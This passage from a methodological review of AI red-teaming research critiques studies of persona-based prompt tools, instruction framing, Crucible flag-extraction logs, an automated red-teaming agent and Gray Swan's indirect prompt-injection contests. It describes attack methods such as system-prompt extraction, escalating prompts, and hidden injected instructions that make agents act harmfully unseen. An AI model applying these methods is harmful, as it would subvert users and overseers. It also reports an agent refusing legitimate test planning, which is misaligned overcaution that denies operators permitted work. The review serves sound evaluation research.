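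Ten of the 11 participants wrote about themselves in at least one persona, and tended to cover their hobbies and personal background. For example, one wrote about being a developer who worked on AI safety and liked rock climbing. When participants wrote in the third person, they usually invented someone with useful skills, such as a spy named Jake who spoke three languages and had posed as an English teacher in Moscow.

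Deng and colleagues found that people who wrote personas in the first person were more reluctant to push the prompts towards serious harm. One said, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." The only participant who never wrote a first-person persona preferred to invent a fictional character. This fits a concern from research on red teamers' well-being that playing a harmful role can be upsetting even when nobody gets hurt.

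The pattern is plausible, but Deng and colleagues support it with remarks from only two people. They do not count how often participants held back or compare the severity of the resulting prompts. The characters also differed, and a spy or an expert in psychological manipulation would probably make more harmful requests than a developer who goes rock climbing, whichever pronoun the writer used. A study could separate the effects of character and pronoun by asking people to write the same character in both the first and third person.

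If the reluctance is real, it would affect which prompts end up in a test set. First-person personas might produce milder prompts than invented characters would, but ones that sound more like those of actual users. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and suggest that red teamers switch between the two. Authenticity was already a problem, since one participant thought that most of the generated prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group, not members of it.

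All the participants were surprised by at least some of the prompts the tool wrote from their own personas. One participant's persona was a product designer. The tool made the designer tired of accessibility work and had them ask for help with a speech dismissing the needs of disabled people, and the model complied. The participant had not thought of using the persona that way. Another said that some of the prompts were not things they would say but were still useful for getting past safeguards.

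People often used the suggestions as a starting point. One participant compared them to brainstorming ideas for cocktails, which didn't have to be followed strictly. Another saw a suggestion to stress the persona's technical skill, decided to stress professional urgency instead, and got the model to comply. Four participants revised a persona after seeing what the tool did with it. This is good evidence that the tool gave people ideas they hadn't had, since they can best judge what surprised them. Finding out whether other red teamers had already tried those ideas would require comparing the prompts with existing collections.

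### Whether personas made red teaming more effective

Deng and colleagues say in their introduction that working with the automated methods "led to more effective red-teaming overall". Supporting this claim would require comparing success rates with and without the tool, but they do not report how many attacks succeeded in each part of the session.

Each participant performed between 15 and 21 recorded actions, with an average of 17.2. Totals per session were higher with the persona tool than with manual work, but the rate per unit of available time was not.

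| Action | Average per person | Time available | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual edits, unaided | 4.5 | 10 minutes | 0.45 per minute |
| Manual edits, with personas | 5.8 | 30 minutes | 0.19 per minute |
| Writing personas | 3.9 | 30 minutes | 0.13 per minute |

Participants made an edit about every two minutes when working alone and about every five minutes with personas. These counts do not show whether the tool made them faster or slower, because participants using personas also had to write them and read the generated prompts, and one edit to a good draft may achieve more than several edits to a bad one.

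Deng and colleagues also found that when participants used personas, those who made more edits to the generated prompts had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). They conclude that it is more productive to keep editing a prompt than to keep writing new personas. One participant wrote four personas, made nine edits and had four successful attacks. Another, P03, wrote the most personas, made three edits and had no successes.

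The correlations have a simpler explanation, though this advice may still be sound. Each edit is another chance to succeed. If every edit had a 30% chance of working, someone who made three would expect about one success and someone who made nine nearly three, even if they were equally skilled. Writing personas also leaves less time for editing, which could explain the negative correlation. People may also have edited more because they were already getting results. A success rate per edit would have helped separate these explanations.

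The paper is inconsistent about participant P03, which matters in a study of only 11 people. Deng and colleagues report no successes for P03 in the passage on correlations, but later describe P03 using one of the tool's suggestions to get past the model's safeguards. They may have counted successes differently in the two places, but they don't explain the difference. They say that most of their quantitative comparisons were underpowered, meaning that the sample was too small to detect likely effects, and that they report only the robust relationship, which they present as a hypothesis for later studies to test.

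The design would make any comparison between the parts difficult. By the time participants reached the personas, they had practised for 20 minutes and seen examples of many attack styles. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made people more fluent with the persona tool, and that tiredness could have made them less fluent. Participants also had three times as long to find a successful attack with personas as they did alone. They worked from three supplied seeds in the unaided part but could choose their seeds when using personas, which may have let them pick easier ones.

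The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks and referrals, so the group may have been unusually willing to like the tool. Even so, no participant thought it should replace human red teamers or produce finished test data. Two saw it as a cheap alternative when no people were available. Others valued how it made the work feel, and one said it was "more like collaborative brainstorming" than adversarial work.

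### The automated version

In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) also tested personas without any human red teamers. They added personas to RainbowPlus, an automated method that rewrites seed prompts using risk categories and attack styles. The researchers wrote some of the personas, which stayed fixed. For others, a language model wrote a new persona to suit each seed, scored how well the new and current personas fitted the seed, and kept the higher-scoring one.

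In that first paper, GPT-4o wrote the prompts, answered them as the target model, and judged the answers. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0.11 with RainbowPlus alone to 0.28 with the best persona. The 2026 paper reuses these GPT-4o results and adds five more target models, so the two papers are not independent tests. The table gives averages for the six models.

| Condition | ASR | Diversity score |
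|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| With a fixed political strategist | 0.210 | 0.553 |
| With a fixed historical revisionist | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| With a fixed stay-at-home mother | 0.143 | 0.565 |
| With a fixed yoga instructor | 0.133 | 0.633 |
| With generated expert personas | 0.223 | 0.632 |
| With generated everyday users | 0.160 | 0.670 |

Generated experts gave the best balance, with clear gains on both measures. The two fixed everyday users had slightly raised the ASR on GPT-4o alone but lowered it across six models, which is a good reason not to trust a result from a single target. The historical revisionist had the highest ASR, probably because that persona moved requests into the past. Some of its successes may be less serious, since a question about how people did something a century ago can have a legitimate answer. GPT-4o judged all the responses in the second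 paper too, and Deng and colleagues report no human check of its judgments.

The six target models were two versions each of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 and Gemini 2.5. All date from 2024 or 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models, so these success rates are not reliable estimates for current systems. The comparison between conditions is more likely to apply to newer models than the rates are, though nobody has shown that it does.

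In the 2025 paper, Deng and colleagues say that they did not design the method to imitate what red teamers with the generated personas' backgrounds would do, and that personas can be stereotypical. Prompts written by a program using a yoga instructor persona may add variety to a dataset, but they do not show which attacks a real yoga instructor would think of.

### Comparing assisted and unaided work

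In both user studies, red teamers learned the tools within an hour, found them pleasant to use and got new directions for their prompts. The studies don't show that these prompts make better test data than prompts the same people would have written on their own. Yeh and colleagues had no unaided condition and no target model, while Deng and colleagues had both but did not report the results in a way that allows a comparison.

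*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, a study of a similar tool for a different task, shows that such a comparison is practical. Its 16 participants, all university students, wrote instructions for a language model to moderate comments on a campus website or restaurant reviews. They also built a set of test comments to check whether the model followed their policy. Each participant spent up to ten minutes with the full tool, which generated difficult comments and variations on them, and up to ten minutes with a version that required them to write the test comments themselves. The researchers varied the order of the two versions and used a different website for each.

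| Result | Writing by hand | With the full tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of test set | 7.94 | 14.19 |
| Test comments that exposed a failure | 23 of 86 (26.7%) | 93 of 179 (51.9%) |
| Categories covered | 49% | 58% |

On average, each person found about 1.4 failures in ten minutes by hand and 5.8 with the tool, or roughly 9 and 35 per hour. The Amplio study lacks such rates. Equal time matters because the tool's advantage would be hard to interpret if people had used it for half an hour but worked by hand for only ten minutes.

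The gap probably overstates how many different faults the tool helped people find. After a failure, the tool generated similar comments, so several of the 93 may represent the same fault. Participants also decided for themselves what counted as a failure. The researchers acknowledge that coverage was higher partly because there were more comments. Coverage rose much less than the number of failures, as one would expect if many of the extra failures were similar.

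The result may not apply to red teaming. The students were testing whether a model followed a policy they had written, and professionals are likely to be better than students at inventing difficult cases by hand, which would narrow the gap. A study of red teamers would also need a more realistic baseline. Fifteen of the 18 people who tried Amplio already used language models every day or every week, so many would probably use an ordinary chatbot if they had no specialised tool. A study could give them equal time with no tool, with a chatbot and with a specialised tool, and measure whether they find more distinct failures with the specialised tool than with the chatbot.

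## How the instructions given to red teamers shape what they find

Red teamers usually start from written instructions, and the wording may affect both what they look for and how often they succeed. Psychologists use the term *framing effect* for people's tendency to make different choices when the same problem is worded differently. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in red teaming. They reviewed the instructions used in earlier work, then ran a simulation in which language models attacked other models under differently worded instructions.

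### How instructions differ

The review covers 228 exercises and methods. People did the red teaming in 38 of them, and the other 190 were automated. The researchers found thirteen dimensions on which instructions vary, of which these six probably matter most for people:

| Dimension | Range in exercises with people |
|---|---|
| Scope | From any harmful behaviour to one named field, such as healthcare |
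| Definition of harm | From none to several categories with criteria for each |
| Examples | From none to suggested topics, or contrasts between right and wrong attacks |
| Expertise | From none required to a specialised degree |
| Time | From 30 minutes to two weeks |
| Payment | From $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for ten hours |

The other seven are the length of the instructions, the system under attack and how testers reach it, rules of conduct, the tester's role, the method of evaluation, the required format of reports, and whether everyone works at the same time.

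Similar red-teaming exercises can set testers different tasks. In 2022, Anthropic told crowdworkers to make an assistant behave badly, without defining harm. In a similar project in 2021, Meta asked for offensive language and defined three kinds: hate speech, personal attacks and profanity. A tester who got the assistant to politely explain how to rob a bank would have completed Anthropic's task but not Meta's.

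Instructions for people also differ from those for programs. People usually get an objective first, sometimes followed by suggested strategies and a list of things not to do. For example, the security company Gray Swan told its testers to record whether they could have deleted data, but not to delete it. Programs often get a role, such as "expert red-teaming assistant", with little explanation of what that expertise is. Many are also told to ignore ethical and legal limits, probably because the attacking model's safety training would otherwise make it refuse. Automated methods often give the attacker a score after each try, whereas human exercises usually leave evaluation until after the attack.

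### The simulation

Feffer and colleagues took five real templates, all written for people, and had a language model rewrite each one for different risks. Only the Gray Swan template was written for professionals.

| Template | Intended readers | Words | Examples | Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Crowdworkers | 169 | Yes | No |
| Meta | Crowdworkers | 138 | No | Yes |
| KAIST, a South Korean university | People with experience of a stereotype | 73 | No | No |
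| Gray Swan | Cybersecurity professionals | 159 | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Entrants in a public competition | 373 | Yes | Yes |

The risks came from three domains: harm to people's autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm. The instructions described each domain at three levels of detail. For autonomy, the broad version named the whole domain, the middle version named copyright and other intellectual property, and the very specific version added a request for a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*. Combining the five templates with the three domains and three levels gave 45 sets of instructions. The attacker wrote 100 prompts from each set, and the researchers ran them against five open-weight models, making 22,500 attacks. After removing failed responses, they had 20,812 to analyse.

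GLM-4.7-Flash both rewrote the instructions and carried out the attacks. Its first drafts did not work, so the researchers improved them with PAIR, a method that repeatedly revises a prompt based on the target's answers. They used the same settings throughout. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored every response from 1 to 10, and 6 or more counted as a success. An attempt includes the starting prompt and all its revisions, so these attack success rates (ASRs) aren't comparable with rates per message.

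To separate the influences on success, Feffer and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results. If *p* is the probability that an attack succeeds, the model has this form:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + detail + length + examples + definitions + domain + template + target

The quantity *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of success. At a success rate of 20%, the odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The model estimates how the odds change with each of the four instruction properties when the others stay the same. The last three terms account for differences in success rate between domains, templates and targets.

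### What changed the success rate

All four properties were statistically significant. These are the rates before any adjustment:

| Property | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail of the risk | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, very specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Examples had the largest raw difference, at 7.3 percentage points, but the statistical evidence was strongest for length. Short instructions did better than long ones after adjusting for the other influences. Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge and long ones give it material for a convincing story, while medium ones restrict it without helping much. Together, the four properties explained only about 6% of the variation in outcomes.

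The effect of detail also differs by domain. Very specific instructions had a higher success rate than the middle level only for psychological harm, where the rate was 20.7% with broad instructions, 16.0% at the middle level and 22.7% with very specific ones. For autonomy and physical harm, the rate fell with each increase in detail. Against one target, GLM-5.2, 13.9% of attacks based on broad instructions about physical harm succeeded, compared with only about 5% at the other two levels, where the instructions concerned loss of life. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm leads to prompts that a well-guarded model recognises and refuses.

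The instructions differed in subject as well as in level of detail. An attacker told to look for threats to autonomy might ask a chatbot to take over someone's decisions, while one told to look for copyright violations would ask for something quite different. The drop from the broad to the middle level could therefore reflect, for instance, how well models guard against copyright violations, and have little to do with how precisely the instructions describe a risk.

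Feffer and colleagues argue that the choice of risk domain matters nearly as much as the choice of target. This held for the five open-weight models they compared, which were similar in strength. A typical change of domain multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target by about 1.31. Starting from a success rate of 17%, these would raise it to about 20% and 21%. When the researchers added a proprietary frontier model that was much harder to attack, the typical effect of changing the target rose to a factor of about 5.7, so the comparison does not hold for models in general.

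### Why examples and definitions are hard to separate from the templates

The researchers set the domain and level of detail themselves, but length, examples and definitions came with the templates, so these did not vary independently. Only two templates had examples, with an average success rate of 21.7%, and only two had definitions, with an average of 15.1%. Both pairs include the UK AI Security Institute's template, so the difference comes from the other two templates, Anthropic's and Meta's. If each template had about the same number of valid responses, Anthropic's succeeded roughly 13 percentage points more often than Meta's.

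Other features of Meta's template could also explain its poor results. It limits messages to 30 words and tells testers to avoid clearly offensive wording. With this template, the attacker's first drafts included harmless messages such as "I'm so anxious" and "I've been polite and friendly". PAIR then revised the drafts, but starting from harmless messages may have made success less likely. A professional would probably have read the rules as limits on style and still tried to cause a failure.

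There is also a problem with how the study labelled instructions as having or lacking a definition of the risk. Feffer and colleagues based the labels on the original template, assuming that rewriting preserved its structure, but they gave the rewriting model a definition every time. One version of Anthropic's template, which counts as having no definition, includes "defined as" followed by the definition of copyright harm. The study was therefore partly comparing two sets of instructions that both defined the harm.

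The term "examples" is also loose. Anthropic's template suggests topics and general approaches but doesn't show a complete attack, and Feffer and colleagues' review cites it as a case of instructions that supply no examples. The result is evidence that suggesting topics might help testers, but weaker evidence that showing them complete attacks does.

The 20,812 responses also make the findings look more certain than they are. Length and detail varied across only 45 texts, and the statistical model has no term for the individual text. If one text happened to be unusually clear, all the prompts written from it would benefit, and that benefit could appear in the model as an effect of the text's length.

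Even a real drop in success would not show that definitions make red teaming worse. When people judge their own results, a definition can lower the success rate by ruling out responses they would otherwise have counted. This can't explain the simulation's result, because the judge used the same scoring guide throughout. But under that guide, an attack succeeded if the response broke ethical, legal or safety guidelines, whether or not it contained the harm named in the instructions. Some of the prompts written from instructions about copyright were instead about illegal drugs or stealing card details, and an answer to one of these could still count as a success. A team building a copyright test set might prefer instructions that produce fewer successes but more prompts about copyright.

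### The replication with a frontier model

Feffer and colleagues repeated the simulation with an unnamed proprietary frontier model, using it first as an additional target. When they added its results to those of the other five targets, all four effects kept the same direction and remained significant, though the effect of definitions was only just significant (*p* = 0.050). For the frontier model alone, length no longer had a significant effect.

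The researchers also had a frontier model rewrite the instructions and carry out the attacks. Success rates rose, and length and detail again had clear effects. Examples and definitions had significant effects in the main test only after the researchers removed the template term from the statistical model. They removed it because neither property varies within a template, so the term overlaps with both. But without the term, the effects of other differences between templates, such as Meta's limit of 30 words, can be wrongly attributed to examples or definitions. The replication therefore supports the findings on detail and length better than those on examples and definitions.

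### Evidence from people

No people took part in the simulation, and Feffer and colleagues say that it can't replace research with human participants. Language models are known to react to small changes in their prompts, even in formatting, and they can be very literal. The attacker was given Gray Swan's template, which asks people to test computer systems, and wrote a prompt about climbing the exterior stairs to reach a roof. A professional could recognise that this makes no sense as a message to a chatbot, or ask the organiser what the instructions meant. It is therefore a hypothesis that the same changes in wording would affect professionals in the same way.

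The instructions given to red teamers seem to affect which subjects they cover. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise at Google DeepMind in which 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. A program wrote their instructions by filling in a template with up to five settings, including the rule to break, how aggressive to be and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which demographic group to target. The researchers grouped samples of these conversations, and of earlier ones from Anthropic's dataset and the DEF CON exercise, into 20 clusters by meaning. Three clusters, on gender and race bias, racism and medical topics, contained 56% of the STAR conversations, compared with 9% of Anthropic's and 7% of DEF CON's. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 1% of STAR's conversations and 21% of Anthropic's.

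These differences match the instructions, since STAR asked many red teamers to target groups defined by race or gender. But the exercises also used different people and target models, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap. Weidinger and colleagues argue that their method covers the intended risks more evenly, but they base this largely on looking at a map of the conversations.

The best evidence on how examples in instructions affect what people write comes from outside red teaming. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 tests of language understanding for which crowdworkers had written questions. On average, a test's dominant word pattern appeared in 73% of the examples in its instructions and about 61% of the questions workers wrote. In one reading test, 36% of the examples asked for a name in much the same words, as did nearly 60% of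 the workers' questions. For two of the tests, the researchers also compared questions written with and without examples, and the dominant pattern was much less common without them.

Professional red teamers may be less inclined to copy examples, as their employers often choose them for their originality. Still, the finding suggests that examples could make red teamers' prompts more alike, even if they help more of those prompts succeed. Feffer and colleagues could not detect this effect because they measured success and not diversity. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each writer a different random selection from a varied and growing pool of examples.

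Researchers could settle much of this by randomly assigning professionals versions of one brief that differ only in whether they include a definition or examples. Each group would have the same target model and time limit, and researchers would compare how many distinct failures each group finds. STAR randomly assigned many of its settings to human red teamers, so such a study is practical.

### Publishing the instructions

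Nobody seems to have counted how often red-teaming reports include their instructions. Feffer and colleagues say only that practice "varies widely" among the works they reviewed. Some authors publish the full text, others withhold it to prevent misuse, and some mention red teaming without describing the instructions. Reports may often omit other details too, since the appendix to the review classifies only nine of the 38 exercises with human red teamers by duration and 14 by incentive.

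Research on language processing does have a norm of disclosure. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) includes a standard checklist on which authors state whether they reported the full text of the instructions given to participants, and how they recruited and paid them. But the checklist is for research papers, so it does not cover test sets or safety reports that companies publish on their own websites.

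It is hard to tell why a dataset lacks a certain kind of prompt without seeing the instructions given to the red teamers. Anthropic's 2022 dataset, for example, has no requests for harmful code. The published instructions suggested topics including stereotypes, inappropriate remarks, illegal acts and extremist views, but not code. The gap is therefore weak evidence about whether the models would have written malware, or whether the crowdworkers could have got them to. A reader who had only the conversations might have concluded that people had tried and given up.

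A success rate published without the red teamers' instructions still describes how a model responded to a particular set of prompts, so Feffer and colleagues go too far in calling it "uninterpretable". But it is a poor guide to what other red teamers would find, and two rates based on different instructions may not be comparable. When the exact wording is too dangerous to publish, Feffer and colleagues recommend describing the instructions on the thirteen dimensions. Users of a dataset written by professionals would then at least know which risks the writers had to cover, how the brief defined harm, what examples they saw and how long they had.

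## What records from open platforms show about manual and automated attacks

The user studies of prompt-writing tools followed 29 people for about an hour each, and the simulation of red-teaming instructions involved no people. Public platforms where anyone can attack an AI model record far more activity, including the failed attempts that published test sets leave out, but they usually record much less about who the attackers are.

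Crucible, a free website run by the security company Dreadnode, hosts *capture-the-flag* challenges, puzzles in which a player wins by obtaining a secret string called the flag. In one series, a model's hidden instructions contain the flag and tell the model never to reveal it. In others, players try to make a model repeat an exact phrase, or try to misuse a database or command line that the model controls. Players can type into a chat window or send messages from a program, for which Crucible supplies sample code.

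*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of these challenges over 400 days, from February 2024 to March 2025. It counted success by user and challenge, so one person's work on one challenge is a single case, however many messages it took. The number of solved cases below is calculated from the paper's totals and percentages.

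| Method | Cases | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual only | 6,280 | 2,992 | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 347 | 241 | 69.5% |
| – automated only | 160 | 123 | 76.9% |
| – mixed | 187 | 118 | 63.1% |

The abstract gives the share of users who automated as 5.2%, but this is actually the share of cases (347 of 6,627).

### What persistence does to a success rate

Only 1.97% of the messages succeeded, yet players solved 48.79% of the cases. The average case took about 32 messages. If each had an independent 1.97% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be:

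1 − (1 − 0.0197)^32 = 47%

The close match with the real figure is partly luck, because the success rate per message ranged from 28.14% on the easiest challenge to 0.03% on the hardest, brig1. Players sent 55,201 messages to brig1, about a quarter of the total. Without brig1, the overall success rate per message would rise to about 2.6%.

A few people also sent a large share of the messages. The median user sent 18, and the most active sent 37,698. The rate per message therefore depends heavily on a few persistent players and the hardest puzzles. In the rate per case, someone who quit after three messages counts as much as someone who sent thousands. Persistence did not always lead to a solution, as 41.1% of users never solved anything.

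### How the researchers identified automation

Crucible did not ask players whether they were using a program, so Mulla and colleagues had to infer it. They first divided the logs into sessions, starting a new one whenever a player paused for more than five minutes. They used simple rules to label the clearest sessions, counting a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 messages, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer. They labelled another 159 sessions by hand.

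Next, they trained a classifier on these examples to estimate how likely the remaining sessions were to be automated. It relied most on the number of messages, the variety of internet addresses they came from and the regularity of their timing. They then used two language models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, to check whether a program had sent the messages in the sessions most likely to be automated. In total, they counted 868 of 19,823 sessions as automated. They classified a case as automated if it included at least one of these 868 sessions.

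Claude 3.7 flagged 580 sessions as automated, and GPT-4o flagged 881. The paper says it counted a session if either model flagged it, so the total should be at least 881, but the paper reports 868. It also reports an average of 472.5 messages per automated session. At that average, the 868 sessions would contain about 410,000 messages, nearly twice as many as the whole dataset. The paper's other totals imply an average of at most 72, compared with 8 for manual sessions.

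Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated, particularly when people worked at a steady pace. Such errors could make automation look more effective than it is, since a person who methodically tries one wording after another for an hour may be both easy to mistake for a program and likely to succeed. Some automated sessions were probably labelled as manual too, because someone who pasted in chatbot-written attacks one by one would look like a manual player.

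### Which method was faster

When manual players solved a challenge, they took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for those who automated. The paper describes this as 5.2 times faster, although the ratio of the medians is 7.7. Both medians exclude failures, and manual players failed more often. The times include any breaks but start at a player's first message, so they leave out time spent writing a program beforehand.

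The researchers warn against reading too much into the gap between manual and automated attacks. Few people would write a program for a puzzle they could solve by hand in two minutes, so the quick solutions are mostly manual, and automation appears more often where simpler attempts have already failed.

Manual work was faster by a median of 13 minutes on what the paper calls systematic exploration challenges. On one of these, whatistheflag4, manual players took 3.9 minutes and automated ones took 25.8. Automation was 12 minutes faster on integration challenges, where the model is connected to a database or other software. The systematic exploration result doesn't fit the paper's broader explanation, which is that people are quick because they make creative leaps, while programs are good at systematic search.

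Some of the reported solving times also conflict. For popcorn, a database challenge, the text gives a manual solving time of 167 minutes, but the results table shows that nobody solved it manually. On whatistheflag4, manual solutions were faster by median, but the table gives them an average of 321 hours, compared with 0.6 hours for automated ones. A few players who came back after several weeks could explain the high manual average. The speed results are too inconsistent to support a general rule about which kinds of attack suit people.

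### Whether automation caused the higher success rate

Players chose their own methods, so the gap of nearly 22 percentage points could reflect differences between the players. Those who automated may have known more about programming or security, or cared more about winning. According to the paper, only 3–5% of users automated. That would mean 50 to 84 people account for all 347 automated cases, so a few highly skilled ones could have raised the rate considerably.

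The choice of puzzle does not seem to explain the gap. If manual players had attempted the same mix of challenges as the automated group, with their usual success rate on each, they would have solved about 48%, almost the same as their actual rate. This is a rough calculation from the rounded figures in the paper's table. The automated group also had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. The five exceptions each had only about 2 to 15 automated cases, too few to show much about where people are better.

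Persistence is harder to rule out because the manual and automated labels depend partly on how many messages someone sent. Sessions of ten or fewer messages were always labeled manual, so anyone who tried a challenge briefly, failed and never returned lowered the manual success rate. The same rule also counted puzzles solved in a few messages as manual successes, and the paper does not show which effect was larger. Anyone who sent more than 1,000 messages in one session counted as automated.

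If every message had a 2% chance of success, a person who gave up after 10 messages would have an 18% chance of solving the puzzle, and a program that sent 100 would have an 87% chance, even though its messages were no better.

Mulla and colleagues illustrate manual and automated attacks with two sessions. In one, a player obtained a flag with the twelfth message by disguising the request as a guessing game. In the other, an automated session on the popcorn challenge failed 613 times before a small change to the wording worked. They argue that a person would probably have given up long before then. Automation has an advantage here because programs can make many attempts with little effort. To find out whether programs also choose better attempts, researchers could use the same logs to compare how many cases each method had solved after 10, 50 and 100 messages. Randomly assigning players to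 a method would be better still, since it would also account for differences in skill.

The paper recommends that people devise a strategy and programs carry it out. Cases that mixed manual and automated work succeeded less often than purely automated ones (63.1% against 76.9%), but this is weak evidence against the recommendation. A case needed at least two sessions to count as mixed, which excludes anyone who solved the puzzle in the first session, and many players may have turned to a program only after getting stuck.

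### Why the results may not apply to professional red teamers

Anyone could join Crucible, and Mulla and colleagues do not report users' occupations. Some users were probably professionals, but a median of 18 messages suggests that many were just trying the site. Events also affected who took part. Organisers used Crucible at the Black Hat security conference and at a GovTech event in Singapore, both in 2024, and 598 users had internet addresses in Singapore, more than in any other country. A professional with a brief, a deadline and a salary is less free to quit after three messages, so early quitting should have less effect on professional work.

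Capturing a flag also differs from writing safety test prompts. A flag is either right or wrong, which removes most of the difficulty of judging whether an attack succeeded, but it also makes repeated guessing worthwhile. Once players have the flag, they have no reason to look for a second way of getting it. A test set, however, needs many different prompts that resemble real threats and cover the risks in a brief. The 614 messages from the popcorn session would make a poor test set because so many are variations on one database query. Extracting a secret also belongs mainly to what NVIDIA calls security red teaming, whereas most safety test sets come from content red teaming.

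Most of the challenges ran on models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B, which were already well behind the best systems when the study ended. All the authors worked at Dreadnode, which develops automated red-teaming software and benefits from the conclusion that automation works better. A paper the company published in 2026 cites the 69.5% and 47.6% figures as a reason to automate further.

### Dreadnode's red-teaming agent

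In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an *agent*, a language model that uses software tools to carry out a job with little supervision. They say that red teamers spend weeks writing and connecting code for attacks when they could be probing models. The operator gives the agent a goal in ordinary language. The agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of transforming a prompt, such as translating it or adding a role, then writes a program and runs it. A language model scores the answers, and the system compiles a report.

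In the paper's case study, one operator used an agent to test Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, on 68 goals involving harmful content and bias. The agent used three attack methods. One begins with harmless questions and escalates, while the other two have a language model draft several prompts and develop the most promising. In about three hours, the agent made 674 attacks, consisting of 7,727 trials, and nobody wrote any code. Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of 85%.

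Their own breakdown gives a lower figure:

- The model complied fully in 401 attacks (59.5%).
- It complied partly in 20 (3.0%).
- It refused in 253 (37.5%).

The 85% comes from dividing 573 "findings" by 674 attacks. Only 421 attacks got even partial compliance, so the other 152 findings must be refusals. The system rated the same number of findings as low severity, with scores from 0.3 up to 0.5 out of 1, so it seems to have counted weakly scored refusals as successes. Kimi K2, the model that wrote the attacks, also judged the results.

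The success rate here also depends on whether it is measured per trial, per attack or per goal. Each attack included about 11 trials on average, and each goal received about ten attacks. There was one full success for every 19 trials. The paper also gives success rates of 96% to 100% for the three attack methods. These must count something different from the 85% figure, because rates that high could not average 85%. They may be rates per goal.

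Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can misunderstand a goal or choose a poor strategy, that automated judges make mistakes, and that no catalogue of attacks is complete. They say that the test took three hours because it covered a limited range of attacks and harms, and that a full assessment takes days. They did not compare the agent's choices with those of expert red teamers. The paper's title says that the work has gone from weeks to hours, but they measured only the time the agent's test took.

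Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* adds that Llama Scout was a mid-size model released in April 2025, so the result is little evidence about frontier models. Dheekonda told the publication that skilled people are still better at long and subtle reasoning, context-dependent social engineering, combining exploits in new ways, and testing systems with little history of attacks. He also said the agent sometimes refuses to plan a legitimate test because its underlying model treats the goal as harmful, much as GPT-4o mini refused to help some of the red teamers who tried Amplio.

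### What throughput means when a program writes the prompts

The case study averaged about 225 attacks and 134 full successes per hour. These figures mostly reflect the speed of the software, because the operator did not write the prompts and the goals came from datasets Dreadnode already had. Doubling the agent's attacks per goal would raise the output without any more thought from the operator, much as moving Amplio's slider did.

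When a person sets goals and checks results, throughput should be the number of distinct, confirmed failures per hour of that person's time. Dheekonda and colleagues say that the operator only described objectives and reviewed results, but they do not report how long this took. If stating the goals took an hour and checking each of the 573 findings took two minutes, the person would have worked for about 20 hours, and the 401 full successes would come to 20 per hour instead of 134. If several successes on the same goal count as one failure, there were at most 68 failures, or 3.4 per hour.

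This is still quick, and a team could save time by checking only the most serious findings. But by this calculation, review can take much longer than generation. Help Net Security also expects the valuable skill to become triage, deciding which of several hundred findings are real risks and which are scoring errors. An automated tool that produces fewer but more varied findings might therefore save a red teamer more time than one that produces thousands.

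### The Gray Swan Arena

Prize contests produce another large body of records. The security company Gray Swan has run its Arena platform since September 2024, paying people who get AI models to break their rules. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes in one contest in spring 2025, a success rate of about 3.4%.

A later three-week contest tested *indirect prompt injection*, in which the attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successful attacks by 464 participants against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. Participants could see the result of each attempt before deciding whether to submit it for judging.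 They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634, so the success rate was 3.2% per attempt and 12.8% per submission.

Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. However, the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so some successes may be slight variations on one attack. A few skilled people also strongly influenced the results, and participants could reuse attacks that had worked on one model against another.

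Prizes also affect the data. The human contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), for example, paid extra for the shortest successful prompt, while someone writing a realistic test set would have little reason to favor short prompts.

Crucible's comparison can't be repeated with the Arena's records because the Arena's rules have restricted automation. In June 2025, Gray Swan required participants to write every attack by hand. By August, it let participants in *Proving Ground*, its weekly practice series, use AI tools to help write attacks as long as a person sent each message. A "manual" attack in these records may therefore have been written by a language model.

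On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena to focus on agents, with a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. A person must still direct each agent under test. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), participants attack agents in software that companies deploy, which should make the records more realistic than those of chatbot puzzles.

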